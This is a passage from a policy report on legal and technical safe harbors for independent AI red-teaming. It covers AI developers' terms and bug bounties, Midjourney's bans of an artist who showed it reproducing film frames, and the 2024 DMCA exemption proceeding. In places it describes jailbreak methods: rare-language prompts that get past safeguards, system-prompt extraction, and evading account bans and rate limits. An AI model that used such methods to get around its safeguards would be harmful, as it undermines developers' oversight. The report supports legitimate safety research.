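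## How Google, Meta, Midjourney, Cohere and Inflection responded

None of the other five developers in the 2024 survey appears to have replied publicly to the letter. Some rewrote their rules in the following years, though not always as the organizers wanted. Cohere, for example, had allowed adversarial attacks on its models, but by the end of 2024 it banned jailbreaking with narrow exceptions.

### Google

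In June 2023, Google said it would expand its bug bounties to "reward and incentivize research around AI safety and security" (quoted in Longpre et al.). Four months later it published criteria for reports about AI. It would pay mainly for attacks that could harm other people or expose secrets (Google, 2023). Qualifying attacks included changing a victim's account with a hidden prompt, extracting sensitive private information from a model's training data, and extracting the exact weights of a confidential model.

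Google did not pay for reports of jailbreaks, such as using a rare language to get around a model's safeguards, because a jailbreak affects only the session of the person who typed the prompt. It also excluded harmful answers that anyone could find online and outputs that seemed to reproduce copyrighted works. It asked people to report jailbreaks and copyright findings through a separate channel.

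Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also forbade her test, because it banned attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". Google kept the ban when it rewrote the policy on December 17, 2024, but added an exception that could help researchers. The new *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) says Google "may make exceptions" for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google's announcement, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, also mentioned journalistic uses.

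That list includes the artists and journalists who would have been hard to accommodate under the organizers' registration procedure. But the word "may" means Google is not required to make an exception. The policy provides no way to request one in advance, so the tester would have to run her study and hope Google agreed that it had scientific value. Google also said the update did not change how it enforced its rules.

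Google's general terms of service include a narrower exception. They ban jailbreaking and adversarial prompting "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs", according to text recorded by ConductAtlas. Google's public AI bounty doesn't accept jailbreaks, which limits the exception's usefulness. A tester could argue that her work is part of a safety program because Google invites people to report jailbreaks through a feedback button, but Google could dispute that the button counts as a program.

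A researcher who tested Google's safety protections would also risk more than a chatbot account. Google says on a help page about enforcing its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations, including attempts to get around safety protections. It notifies users of confirmed violations, and repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the person's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email and files. Users can appeal through a link in the restriction notice. Longpre and colleagues had found no appeals process at Google in March 2024, so this looks like an improvement, though Google promises neither an independent reviewer nor a deadline.

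### Google's separate bounty for AI

Until 2025, Google handled AI reports through a bounty for "abuse risks". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define these as product features that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. The AI criteria excluded a model that writes propaganda in one language and refuses to in another, though it seems to fit that definition fairly well.

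In October 2025, Google moved AI into its own bug bounty program. The new program offers up to $20,000 for a report, or $30,000 with bonuses for quality and novelty, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The highest rewards are for flaws in Search, the Gemini apps and Google Workspace. Jailbreaks are still out of scope, and so are prompt injections and "alignment issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. A prompt injection that takes over someone else's account presumably still counts as a security bug, since Google had paid for those before.

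Google's engineers wrote that they did not believe a bounty was the right way to handle problems with content. They asked people to keep reporting jailbreaks through the feedback tools inside each product. Excluding jailbreaks from a bounty is defensible, because one jailbreak can have thousands of variants and a company would soon become unwilling to pay for each. But a feedback form is a poor substitute for a disclosure policy, which would let a researcher agree on a publication date and learn what the company would tolerate.

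SecurityWeek reported that Google had paid outsiders more than $430,000 for AI-related reports by the time the new bounty opened. Much of that may have gone to people Google had picked. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 that produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the $430,000 includes the Tokyo payments, uninvited researchers had earned very little from AI reports in two years. For comparison, Google paid more than $17 million across all its bounties in 2025.

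### Meta

Meta let people download Llama 2's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so a researcher can test it on her own computer. Her prompts, even requests for propaganda, never reach Meta, so the company can't flag them, and she has no account for it to close.

Local copies have scientific advantages too. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers often need a model that stays the same throughout a study, but a company can change or retire the version behind an API at any time. Researchers also want to see the model's internal scores and to compare the versions from before and after it was trained to refuse harmful requests. Running a downloaded model also lets them know which parts are running, whereas when a hosted chatbot refuses a request, an outsider can't easily tell whether the model declined, a separate filter blocked the prompt, or the website cut off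 the answer.

The same feature limits what she can conclude, because if Meta adds filters to a chatbot on its own servers, tests of the bare model will not show how well the chatbot behaves. Her protection also depends on Meta continuing to release the weights of the models people use.

Researchers who download a model's weights are still bound by its license. According to Longpre and colleagues, section 5(c) of the Llama 2 license ended a person's access if model outputs became part of intellectual property litigation. Suppose a novelist got Llama 2 to recite pages of her book and used the output as evidence in a copyright suit against Meta. She would lose her right to use the model, even though it would still run on her computer. A researcher who published the same finding without suing would not trigger the clause, so it was a much smaller threat to ordinary red teaming than a ban on jailbreaks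 would have been. It mattered most to authors and artists, who had the strongest reasons to look for copied work and might well want to sue over it.

Meta also ran a bounty that covered Llama 2. It accepted "integral privacy or security issues", including ways to make the model leak its training data, such as model inversion, in which an attacker works backward from a model's answers to the data behind them. Longpre and colleagues thought Meta's safe harbor for such work provided "limited benefit" because the company kept sole discretion over who had acted in good faith. Propaganda and bias seem to have been outside the bounty's scope, so Meta made no legal promise to researchers studying them, though having a local copy of the model gave them practical protection.

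Meta had widened its bounties by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, credits Meta with bounties that cover "catastrophic risk factors". These could help someone who found that a model gave useful instructions for a biological weapon, but a study of hate speech in a little-used language would be harder to fit under that heading.

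### Midjourney's bans of Reid Southen

The best-documented suspensions in the campaign's files are Midjourney's bans of Reid Southen, who later co-wrote the organizers' paper. In December 2023, Southen, a concept artist whose film credits include *The Matrix Resurrections* and *The Hunger Games*, tried an early version of Midjourney v6. He found that short prompts about well-known films produced pictures almost identical to shots from them, and that the model also readily drew the Simpsons.

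These prompts referred to the films, so they did not show whether a user could copy something by accident. To find out, Southen joined Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of AI companies. For *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which IEEE Spectrum published in January 2024, the two wrote prompts that named no film or character. Midjourney still returned recognizable pictures of Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and others. They also got whole film frames without asking for a particular film, using only the word "screencap" and routine settings.

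In two weeks, Marcus and Southen collected hundreds of examples of recognizable characters. They found the same problem in OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which they used through Microsoft's Bing. They called similar results from text models "existence proofs", which establish that copying happens but not how often, and they warned that the same prompt might give another user a different picture. Still, someone who asked for a generic scene could unknowingly publish a near-copy of a film studio's work.

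Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped his history the same day, according to Marcus in *An artist fights back and Midjourney*. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney will find you and collect that money*, Southen also reported that the company had removed him from its group on Discord, the chat service where many people used Midjourney. He opened a new account and posted more results, and Midjourney banned him again. He created two more accounts to finish the project and lost those as well.

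Midjourney closed as many as four of Southen's accounts, although he told VentureBeat about three bans, the same number given in the summary of the IEEE Spectrum article. Midjourney did not refund his subscriptions, which had cost him nearly $300 in total.

Marcus and Southen concluded that Midjourney had "apparently sought to suppress" their findings. Midjourney does not seem to have given its own account. The first ban came right after Southen's posts, which supports their conclusion. But a company worried about lawsuits from film studios also has a reason to stop a user who keeps producing copied frames, whatever his purpose. Midjourney could have addressed that worry by asking Southen what he was doing, but according to Longpre and colleagues, it banned him without warning or justification.

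Southen is an awkward example for the organizers because, on a strict reading, their draft would not have protected him. He posted his first results almost immediately. In his defense, Midjourney had no disclosure policy, so there was no agreed waiting period. The case also shows that a 90-day wait is a poor fit for some findings. Secrecy makes sense when publication would help attackers, but other artists had an interest in learning quickly that Midjourney was copying work like theirs.

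### Midjourney's terms

Just before Christmas 2023, Midjourney added a rule to its terms of service against using the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others". Violators might face legal action or a permanent ban. Marcus and Southen thought this might discourage red teaming or even rule it out. Longpre and colleagues go further, describing the change as a penalty for copyright research. The rule does not mention research, and a tester could say that she was trying to detect infringement, not commit it. But she would have to produce the infringing image to detect it, so she would be relying on Midjourney to accept the distinction.

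Midjourney warned more bluntly elsewhere in its December 2023 terms that if a user knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". It added that it might try to make the user pay its legal fees. Although the passage was clearly aimed at infringing customers, a researcher could still worry that a film studio might see her published examples and sue Midjourney over them.

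The "come find You" line no longer appears in Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on May 27, 2026, but most of the legal risk remains, in more conventional language. Users must now cover Midjourney's costs, including lawyers' fees, for third-party claims that arise from their use of the service. If a studio sued over the researcher's pictures, Midjourney could use this clause to make her cover its costs, without having to show that she had knowingly infringed anything.

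The rule from Christmas 2023 is still there, too. Other terms would get in the way of independent evaluation even if a tester avoided copyright altogether:

- Midjourney can suspend or ban anyone "at any time, and for any reason".
- It does not refund the current subscription period.
- Each user may have only one account, so Southen's method of signing up again would now be a violation in itself.
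- Users may not operate the service with automated tools, which rules out most large studies.
- Disputes go to a private arbitrator in California, with limited exceptions.

The last of these would weaken a legal safe harbor if Midjourney adopted one. An arbitrator rather than a court would usually decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, and each side would pay its own lawyers even if the researcher won.

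Midjourney makes no exception for research. Its community guidelines describe the company's attitude to enforcement frankly: "We are not a democracy."

### Cohere

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, started with the most permissive rule on adversarial testing of the seven developers. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues quoted a note in Cohere's *Usage Guidelines*: "Intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks are allowable". Testers had to immediately report any output that violated the guidelines, and could use it only to document the attack "in a responsible manner".

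This gave the rare-language tester something that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy offered. If Cohere's rules allow adversarial attacks, she does not break the contract by making one, and Cohere would have little basis for suing her. The note also seemed to let her publish, since a paper documents the result of an attack. But Cohere did not promise to keep her account open, and it reserved the right to end access over harms that its guidelines did not list. The guidelines prohibited attacks that extract personal information from a model, so it was unclear whether she could test for privacy leaks. Developers also needed Cohere to approve their planned use before they could use the API.

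The note no longer appears in Cohere's *Usage Policy* (2024), last updated on November 21 of that year. The policy bans users from bypassing restrictions "through jailbreaking, prompt injection attacks, or automation". In a section on research exceptions, Cohere says that it encourages responsible security and safety research, and that "limited exceptions" are possible for researchers who get specific authorization or follow its Responsible Disclosure Policy, which applies to security research. The company asks anyone whose safety research falls outside that policy to get in touch by email.

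A tester could once start work as soon as she had access to the API. Now she has to write to Cohere and wait for an answer, and Cohere states no criteria or deadline. Security researchers may be better off, because Cohere's *Trust Center* describes the disclosure policy as the rules for a bug bounty, and the 2024 survey had found no bounty at Cohere. So in the months after the letter, Cohere moved closer to the arrangement the organizers had criticized elsewhere, in which people who find security flaws have a defined way to report them and people who study what the model writes need case-by-case permission.

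Cohere does not appear to have explained the change. It sells to banks and governments, so it may have wanted terms that looked like its competitors'. Unlike Midjourney, Cohere names safety research in its new section as something it might approve.

### Inflection

In 2023 Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, called red teaming "the engine at the heart of our evaluation framework", which Longpre and colleagues quote. Inflection was referring to work by its own safety team and by outside experts it commissioned. It offered uninvited testers neither a safe harbor nor a bug bounty.

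Inflection is not known to have adopted either safe harbor. Its response soon mattered much less because, later in March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned from its consumer chatbot toward products for businesses.

### Comparisons of support for outside research

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies on access for safety researchers, recording whether each gave outsiders deeper access to its models and whether it offered them mentoring or money. In 2026, the institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It gathered public documents and survey answers up to June 3, and seven outside experts then graded each company in each area. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

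The table combines the two for companies that appear in both. The risk assessment grade is the most relevant because that area includes bug bounties and outside testing before release.

| Company | Deeper access (2025) | Mentoring or funding (2025) | Risk assessment (2026) | Overall (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employee-level access for one outside researcher | Fellowships, many mentors, API credits | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
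| OpenAI | Public tool for further training of models | One mentor, API credits, $10 million in grants in 2023 | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Weights of a lesser model, Gemma 3 | Many mentors | C+ | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Weights of its leading model | None found | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Weights of its leading model | None found | F | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | Weights of an older model, Grok-1 | None found | D- | F (0.65) |
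| DeepSeek | Weights of its leading model | None found | F | F (0.47) |

The institute found no mentoring or funding for outside researchers at the three companies that released the weights of their best models in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI funded research but kept their leading models' weights private. DeepSeek therefore served researchers who wanted to test a model without anyone's permission better than Anthropic did, even though Anthropic's overall grade a year later was far higher.

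The grades are a rough guide to how a company treats uninvited testers. The risk assessment area also covers a company's internal tests and the evaluations it commissions, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute put OpenAI first in that area partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing", which can include testers OpenAI chose. In 2026 the institute had one indicator for bug bounties and another for supporting external safety research, but none specifically for lawsuits or account suspensions, so adopting both safe harbors in full would not necessarily change a company's grade.

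Midjourney, Cohere and Inflection do not appear in either comparison. Midjourney's absence matters most because the company had suspended more researchers than any other developer the organizers knew of.

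## Requests to the United States government

While asking AI companies for voluntary promises, the organizers also asked federal officials to reduce researchers' legal risk. On March 19, 2024, two weeks after the open letter, they filed comments in a copyright proceeding that could have exempted AI researchers from Section 1201 of the DMCA, which bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The government rejected the exemption that October, mainly because it thought Section 1201 was not what hindered the research.

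### How the exemptions work

Congress passed the ban in 1998 and added a safeguard in case the ban blocked lawful uses of copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register takes written comments, holds hearings and consults NTIA, which is part of the Commerce Department.

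Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024). Valuable research can therefore fail to qualify if something other than the ban is hindering it. Exemptions also expire unless someone petitions to renew them. In 2024 nobody asked to renew one that helped disabled people play video games with alternative controllers, so the Register could not recommend keeping it.

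The Copyright Office received 11 petitions for new or expanded exemptions in that round and sorted them into seven classes. Class 4, on generative AI research, began with a petition from Jonathan Weiss, the founder of an IT consulting firm. He asked for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models solely to study their biases, such as racial, gender and ethnic biases. He proposed no legal wording and did not speak at the hearing, so others made most of the argument.

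### The case for an exemption

The other supporters wanted a broader exemption than the one in Weiss's petition. The Hacking Policy Council drafted an exemption for "good-faith AI trustworthiness research", meaning tests for bias, discrimination, copyright infringement or harmful outputs. Researchers would have to work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results primarily to make the system more trustworthy. The draft included a warning that they could still be liable under other laws, including the CFAA. Klyman, Longpre and others from MIT, Princeton and Stanford backed this wording as the Joint Academic Researchers and attached the open letter to their comments.

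An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but HackerOne argued that it might not cover research into bias, discrimination and other algorithmic flaws. The organizers had found the same gap in companies' safe harbors. HackerOne also pointed out that a model's owner might welcome research when another business running the model did not.

To win the exemption, its supporters had to identify the technical measures that researchers bypass. At a hearing on April 17, 2024, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council described someone who tests an AI system for discrimination and loses her account. She then opens another with a new email address, and perhaps a new credit card and internet address, although the terms allow only one account per person. Geiger argued that opening the second account circumvents the suspension, according to the transcript of the U.S. Copyright Office's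 *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024).

Longpre told the same hearing that researchers feared liability for breaking terms of service, getting around guardrails or opening new accounts after a ban. He cited the open letter as evidence and said 350 researchers had signed it, so it had nearly all its signatures within six weeks.

Geiger, Klyman and Longpre met Copyright Office officials again on August 14 and summarized their arguments in Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024). Besides suspensions, they listed as technical measures filters on prompts and answers, limits on how many requests an account can send, and restrictions on what a model shows its users. They agreed that terms of service are not a technical measure. They asked the Office to say so explicitly if it thought the measures on their list did not count either. The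 request was sensible because a clear statement that Section 1201 did not apply would have helped researchers nearly as much as an exemption.

### Who opposed it

The opponents came mostly from the entertainment and software industries. They included trade associations for film studios, record companies, video game makers and news publishers; two organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and ACT, an association of app makers. No AI developer is on NTIA's (2024) list of opponents, though some developers may have belonged to an association that took part.

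Many of the objections concerned products other than chatbots. The Hacking Policy Council's draft applied to programs on any device "on which an AI system operates", and the DVD and Blu-ray groups feared that it would let people break the copy protection on disc players with AI features. Steven Englund, the lawyer for the film, music, game and news associations, raised the same concern about video games and streaming services. The supporters could have addressed much of this concern with narrower wording, but at the hearing several of them argued for covering all AI. Longpre said that facial recognition, for example, also needed testing for bias.

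Morgan Reed of ACT raised a problem closer to the one AI companies face. He said that, to a company, a tester who doesn't contact it in advance is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker," and that blocking her credit card or email address is good security practice. He asked whether the supporters wanted to stop companies from doing that. Geiger replied that they did not, and that no exemption from Section 1201 could do so. He was legally correct, but this also meant that an exemption could do little for a tester whose main fear was losing her account.

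Englund made the most damaging objection. He told the hearing that if researchers were dropping projects because they feared breaking a service's terms, an exemption would not help, since the Copyright Office "can't immunize researchers" from contract liability.

### Support from the Justice Department and others

The Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section wrote to the Copyright Office on April 15, 2024, in favor of protecting the research. Its opinion carried some weight because the department prosecutes crimes under Section 1201. The letter compared research into harmful AI outputs to computer security research and said it "should be similarly exempted". The section also doubted that the existing security exemption was broad enough to cover research on bias, and recommended that the Office consider clarifying or amending the exemption.

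Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who co-chaired the Senate Cybersecurity Caucus, also urged the Copyright Office to expand the security exemption, FedScoop reported. He wanted it to cover safety flaws, including bias and other harmful outputs, and asked for clear signs of good faith so that malicious users could not exploit it.

NTIA also supported an exemption, but disagreed with other supporters about which research methods the law covers. In its September 24 letter, it concluded that opening a new account after a ban was not circumvention, and that limits on requests were not access controls. The only example of circumvention it accepted was a jailbreak that exposes a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. NTIA thought the uncertainty itself burdened research, and asked the Office to state which of the researchers' methods Section 1201 covered.

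### Why the Register recommended against it

The Librarian followed the Register's advice and refused the exemption in a final rule that took effect on October 28, 2024. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register nevertheless called the researchers' work valuable and probably lawful under copyright. If it did involve copying protected works, she thought all four factors that courts use to judge fair use would favor the researchers.

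She first narrowed the proposal to generative AI systems that people use over the internet on a company's servers, because all the evidence of obstacles concerned those systems. The supporters had cited research on downloadable models such as Llama 2, but no case in which that research had been hindered. The Register quoted the organizers as saying that researchers favored Llama because nobody could close their accounts.

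She then considered whether each of three kinds of technical measure controls access to a copyrighted work, and whether researchers get around it in a way the law forbids.

A login system is a standard example of an access control, and someone who broke into one could violate Section 1201. But the researchers described using valid logins, sometimes for accounts they had opened after a ban. Most district courts have held that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention, because the user logs in the normal way. The Register agreed, though she added that she was not approving the conduct.

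A researcher who sends too many prompts in a short time gets an error message. She can set her software to wait longer after each error, a method that OpenAI's own documentation explained and that the Register considered closer to following the rules than evading them. The Register also doubted that switching between internet addresses was circumvention, but there was little evidence on that point.

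The Register divided guardrails into separate filters, hidden instructions added to the user's prompt, and training that makes a model less likely to produce harmful text. She found that none of them works like a lock that opens when the user supplies the right information, since an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get an answer. The line between permitted and forbidden prompts is also unclear. In one study she cited, OpenAI's filters failed to stop 60% of phishing-related content even when the researchers used no special attack.

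On this view, the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt, and the jailbreak doesn't disable or remove anything. A tester who translates her request for propaganda into a rare language defeats the purpose of the safeguard, but she hasn't broken into anything. If the developer punishes her, it does so under its terms of service.

The Register rejected NTIA's exception for hidden instructions based on the evidence before her. She also thought an exemption could do harm by implying that people it did not cover were breaking the law, when they probably were not.

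### The missing evidence of harm

The supporters also failed to show that fear of Section 1201 had stopped any particular study. Their best evidence was *Masterkey*, a paper that tested jailbreaks on chatbots from several companies. The researchers left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiment partly because repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspensions. A later test on Ernie was small for the same reason. The Register accepted this as some evidence that suspensions hinder research, but the researchers had not said that they would have worked around Baidu's restrictions if not for the law.

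Midjourney's treatment of Reid Southen was weak evidence for the same reason. He kept opening new accounts and finished his project, and Midjourney apparently never threatened him with a claim under Section 1201. The organizers had written that suspensions cost researchers hundreds of dollars and that opening new accounts was "not trivial". The Register noted that they gave no source for this and did not compare the cost with a normal research budget.

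She also found no specific example in the organizers' paper of research that anyone had dropped because of Section 1201. The organizers had cited OpenAI's "hacking" allegation against *The New York Times*, which had no clear link to that law, and Weiss's petition, which could not be evidence for itself. The Register also quoted their own statement that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions" to show that legal protection alone would not solve the problem.

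The researchers argued that the Office had not required lawsuits or threatening letters as proof in earlier rounds. The Register agreed that such proof was not strictly necessary. But because she doubted that anyone could win a Section 1201 claim against a jailbreaker, she wanted some objective reason to believe the fear was justified. This is a demanding standard for a chilling effect, but the organizers could have collected signed statements from a few people who had dropped studies, with names removed if necessary.

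### What the refusal left in place

The Register of Copyrights concluded that jailbreaking a chatbot through an ordinary account probably doesn't violate Section 1201. This makes the first clause of the organizers' proposed legal safe harbor, a company's promise not to sue under that section, less important than it seemed in March 2024. A court could still disagree, and the Register based her opinion on the methods that supporters had described, so it wouldn't help someone who broke into a login system.

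Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy" on the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy considered the outcome a partial success in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, but stressed that existing protections generally don't cover flaws unrelated to security.

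The larger obstacle was the companies' control of their own services. The Register's examples showed that, besides suspending researchers, a company can change a model during a study, stop showing the internal scores a researcher was using, or decline to say which model is answering. Copyright officials can't change any of this or stop a company from suing for breach of contract. Even the Hacking Policy Council's draft left researchers exposed to claims under the CFAA.

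The draft exemption covered work on other people's computers only with the owner's or operator's permission, so it would not have helped uninvited testers, who lack that permission. NTIA wanted to drop the condition, but the Register had "significant reservations" about letting people use servers they had no legal right to use. She noted that running a large AI model costs money and that heavy unauthorized use could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services.

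She suggested that Congress might want to act, and invited researchers to return in the next round if they could show that Section 1201 was hindering them. That round has begun, and the Copyright Office has published its proposed exemptions and opened the first comment period, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Any new request for AI research would have to overcome the same objection about cause. Its supporters would do best to find a method, such as extracting hidden instructions, that a developer has called circumvention.

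### Proposals to Congress and federal agencies

In a June 2024 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, campaign organizers Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre proposed that Congress add a safe harbor for generative AI research to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that senators had drafted for social media research. They also wanted the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to run bug bounties for AI safety. The office had already launched one for bias in language models in January 2024.

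Congress could pass a statute that bars companies from enforcing their terms against good-faith research and gives researchers a defense under the CFAA, neither of which the copyright process could do. Simply extending the social media bill to AI companies would not achieve all of this, because the bill did not protect accounts from suspension. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill in any form.

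The organizers repeated the request in their February 2025 brief for Stanford HAI. They had found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and they urged policymakers to make a safe harbor a priority. Almost a year had passed since the letter, so they could argue that companies had had a fair chance to act voluntarily. The finding weakens the argument that companies would solve the problem on their own, though it doesn't show that a law would work better.

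HackerOne has since asked the Justice Department to expand its 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers to cover AI research as well. The department could do this without Congress, and its 2024 letter to the Copyright Office contains most of the reasoning it would need. If research into biased or harmful outputs deserves protection under Section 1201, prosecutors seem to have little reason to treat it less favorably under the CFAA.

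The change would help most in unusual cases, such as when a researcher keeps testing after a company has told her in writing to stop. Most testers would gain only reassurance, because federal prosecutors already have little reason to charge someone for asking a chatbot offensive questions. The department does not appear to have adopted the change.

### What the states did

Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of experts for advice after he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they published in June 2025, was the most prominent state report on the subject. It supported safe harbors for good-faith outside evaluation, drawing on the example of computer security. Its contributors included Percy Liang, who co-wrote the campaign organizers' paper, and Deb Raji, who signed the campaign's letter, so its support is less independent than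 it might seem. But it brought the idea to people who were writing laws.

The legislature took up other parts of the report. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and gives employees who report serious risks some protection from retaliation. It offers no comparable protection to outsiders who find the same risks using their own accounts.

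In August 2026, a review of ten state bills found that none contained a safe harbor for AI-assisted security research, in which someone uses AI as a tool, for example by asking a chatbot to look for flaws in a hospital's software. The rare-language tester is examining the chatbot itself. A bill could protect one kind of research without protecting the other, so the review does not show whether any of the ten would protect people who test AI models. No state appears to have enacted such a protection.

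Illinois took a different approach in SB 315, which requires large developers to commission audits. These companies have so far mostly decided for themselves whom to invite and when. The requirement would prevent them from doing without outside auditors altogether, but it would not guarantee access to any particular evaluator, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

### Why an audit does not protect an uninvited tester

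An auditor does not need a safe harbor because she works under a contract. The developer gives her access, agrees on what she may test, and has no reason to ban an account it set up for her. These permissions cover only the auditor, so even during an audit, an independent researcher who tests the same chatbot in a rare language is still bound by the usual terms, and the developer can suspend her for doing much the same thing as the auditor.

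An audit might make an independent researcher's position slightly worse. A developer that has paid for a thorough outside review can point to it when asked why it bans independent red teaming. Legislators may also feel that they have dealt with outside testing and move on.

There is a good case for putting audits first. A safe harbor permits people to test a model but doesn't require anyone to, and volunteers tend to study the most popular products and the questions that interest them. An audit requirement ensures that someone examines each covered developer. Auditors can also see things that no customer can, such as unreleased models, training records and internal test results. A contract can require the developer to keep the model unchanged during the audit, which would solve one of the problems the Register described.

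The argument is strongest for the most dangerous abilities. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, having a few vetted people test it under strict confidentiality is safer than having hundreds of strangers try from home. The developer also pays for the computing and knows who is responsible for each request, so it doesn't have to guess whether an unusual prompt came from a researcher or a criminal.

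Audits are worse at finding problems that nobody thought to look for. An auditor works from an agreed list, and a developer choosing among several firms may prefer a less inquisitive one. Midjourney would be very unlikely to commission Southen to find out how readily its image generator copied films. An auditor on a fixed budget would also be unlikely to try the same request in dozens of little-used languages, whereas researchers who speak those languages might do so routinely.

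Mandatory audits probably address unreleased models and weapons-related risks better than a safe harbor could, but uninvited testers are likely to find more of the bias, propaganda and copying in products that millions of people already use. A legislature could pass one bill that requires audits and also forbids developers to sue or suspend people for good-faith testing.

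## Standard wording offered to developers in 2025 and 2026

Developers can protect independent testers without a new law, and since the 2024 campaign they have had more wording to choose from. In March 2025, 34 authors, including Shayne Longpre and several others from the campaign, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with legal language for companies to adopt. In January 2026, HackerOne began offering its customers a ready-made safe harbor for AI research. Evaluators have also written rules for their own conduct, including how long they will keep a flaw secret.

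### The March 2025 paper

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel say a company should commit to not taking legal action against a researcher if there is no evidence that the researcher broke the company's rules of engagement, which set out what outsiders may test and how.

This shifts the burden of proof from the researcher to the developer. In 2024, the organizers expected a researcher who was sued to show that she had followed the rules. If a developer suspected, without evidence, that the rare-language tester had shared her prompts with friends before the confidentiality period ended, she might have to prove that she told nobody, which is very hard. Under the 2025 approach, the developer should take no action against her. This protection is limited because it applies only when there is "no evidence" of a violation, and a company could treat one ambiguous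 message as evidence and consider itself free to sue.

The open letter had asked only for voluntary changes, but the 2025 paper also recommends that governments require companies to offer safe harbors, according to Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight Institute and a co-author. It also urges governments to favor AI systems that outsiders have evaluated when deciding what to buy. A purchasing preference might persuade companies that had ignored the letter, since they lost no sales by doing so.

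Account suspensions get less attention. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked for both legal and technical safe harbors, but when Longpre and Appel explain what a safe harbor should contain, they mention only legal action. They want companies to accept anonymous reports, which would make it harder to punish someone for reporting a flaw. But their standard report includes timestamps and instructions for reproducing the flaw, so a developer could find the account by searching its logs for matching prompts.

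### Why the authors tied protection to reporting

Both the 2024 draft and the 2025 paper protect researchers who follow a company's rules, and those rules normally require them to report what they find. This protection is little help to someone who doesn't know where to send a report. Longpre and Appel say that researchers are often unsure what to report, when and to whom, and that many companies offer only an email address. As a result, many researchers report nothing or tell just one developer.

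Telling one developer is often not enough, because a flaw in one model tends to appear in similar models. Suppose the tester tries her trick on four other companies' chatbots and it works on three of them. If she tells only the first company and then publishes, she exposes the other three before they can respond. The paper therefore proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive a single report and pass it to every affected company. In a post published by Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, another co-author compares this to coordinated disclosure in ordinary software, where everyone affected hears about a flaw before the public does.

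A standard report could also help the tester defend herself if the company later accused her of misuse. She would have a record of which system she tested, when she tested it, how to reproduce the flaw, and how often the bad output appears. She also lists on the form which policies the flaw violates. If a chatbot writes propaganda that its developer's usage policy forbids, she would report this as a fault in the chatbot, though the developer's enforcement system might flag the same exchange as misconduct by her.

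The coordination center could forward the researcher's report to all four companies, but it could not make promises on their behalf. If only one offered a safe harbor, the other three would learn from the report that she had broken their terms. A sensible researcher might then go back to reporting to just one company, so the center would work well only if most developers adopted the protection first.

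### HackerOne's statement and the 2024 draft

HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026. The full text, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, is a few paragraphs long and closely resembles the legal safe harbor that the campaign's organizers had drafted. The table compares the two.

| Subject | 2024 draft | HackerOne's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal action by the company | No lawsuits and no threats of them | No lawsuits, and no reporting of the researcher |
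| Getting around safeguards | No DMCA claim | No legal action of any kind |
| Permission | "Authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws | "Authorized activity", with no reference to a statute |
| Terms of service and usage policy | Company waives them for the research | Company waives them for the research "on a limited basis" |
| Legal action by someone else | Company takes steps to make the researcher's good faith known | The same, if she asks and the company has the information |
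| Reporting | Promptly | While the company's program is active |
| Publication | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | No rule |
| Competing products | No rule | Building one may count against good faith |

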